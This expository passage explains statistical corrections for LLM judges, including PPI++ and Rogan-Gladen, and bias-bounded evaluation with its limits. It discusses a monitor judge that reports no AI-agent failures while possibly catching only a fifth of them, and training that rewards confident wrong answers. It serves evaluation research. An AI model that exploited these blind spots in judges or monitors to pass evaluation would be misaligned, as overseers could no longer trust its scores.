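estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

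Suppose the experts find that 68% of A's sampled answers are right, while the judge accepts 77% of the sample and 78.5% of all the answers. The sample was apparently slightly harder than the rest. Setting λ to 0.7, a value chosen to reduce the margin of error, raises the estimate from 68% to about 69%.

Even with PPI++, the margin of error for the gap between the two models is about 5.5 points, which is larger than the true gap of five points. Checking 600 answers from each model would reduce the margin to about four points.

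The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when the error rates come from another source, such as a matched-pair audit, and no experts are available to check new answers. The audit's answers then need to resemble the new ones in difficulty and tone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to calculate a confidence interval for this correction and how to divide the checked sample between right and wrong answers to narrow the interval.

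The correction fails when the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.1, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-point error in the observed score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected score. If they add up to exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge better than random guessing and proposes an alternative based on constrained maximum likelihood.

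*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked AI agents for failures and reported none in one batch. If the judge never raises false alarms, the correction formula also estimates a failure rate of zero, whether the judge catches nearly every failure or only a fifth of them. The paper concludes that nobody can put a limit on the true failure rate without independent human data.

The same paper points out that sensitivity has to be measured in the same unit as the score. A developer who measures how often a judge recognises a true claim can't use that figure to correct an estimate of the share of long answers that are entirely right.

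These methods correct a model's average score but not individual verdicts, so they would not stop training from rewarding a confident wrong answer. They also treat the experts' labels as correct. If tone sways the experts too, their bias will carry over into the corrected score.

### What a guarantee covers

In March 2026, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar proposed bias-bounded evaluation in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*. The method limits how far a measured bias can move a judge's scores, and it doesn't require human labels.

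The developer first has the judge score a batch of answers. The next step is to make many altered copies of the batch, each with a change that shouldn't matter, such as different formatting in one answer, and have the judge score those too. The typical distance between the original and altered scores, Δ, measures the judge's sensitivity to the change. (This is a different quantity from the sensitivity in the accuracy correction.)

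The developer then chooses a tolerance τ and a small probability δ. The guarantee is that a random change of the tested kind will move the final scores by more than τ with a probability of at most δ. The method requires

τ > Δ × √(2 / δ)

With Δ at 0.1 and δ at 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.41, so a tolerance of 0.5 is too strict. Pulling all the scores towards a central value, until they have 35% of their original spread, reduces Δ to 0.035, which is just small enough to meet that tolerance. A two-point gap between answers then becomes 0.7 points. The method also adds a small amount of random noise, but the theorem sets only an upper limit on the noise, so most of the correction comes from the shrinking.

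Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on the 500 ArenaHard questions. Correlations between the final scores and the original rankings ranged from 61% to 99%, and most were above 80%. The paper gives τ as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in another, so it is unclear how strict the guarantee was.

The high correlation shows that the method kept most of the judge's original ranking, including any bias in it. Pulling every score towards the same centre leaves the order unchanged, as does a shared accuracy correction. If tone has put assertive Model A ahead of cautious Model B, A will stay ahead unless the random noise reverses their order. A judge that gave every answer the same score would fully meet the guarantee, even though its scores would be useless.

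The guarantee also applies only to the batch of answers and the kinds of change the developer tested, or to unknown biases whose effect is no larger. Feuer and colleagues tested formatting and how well a judge's scores on separate criteria explained its overall score, but not hedging. A developer could measure hedging with the matched pairs from an audit. But the paper defines each altered copy of the batch as changing only one answer, and a habitually cautious model may hedge in all 500, so the test would need to change them all at once to cover that case. With too few altered copies, the developer could also underestimate Δ, which would make the guarantee weaker than it looks.

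Feuer and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one called Trust or Escalate, which guarantees agreement with people instead. Trust or Escalate uses a sample of human labels to decide how confident a judge must be before its verdict counts. When the judge is less confident, the system passes the case to a stronger model or gives no verdict. For the verdicts it gives, the probability of agreement with people is at least a level the developer chooses. If the people who supply the labels mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the guarantee will hold even when the judge makes the same mistake, so the labels should come from experts with reference answers.
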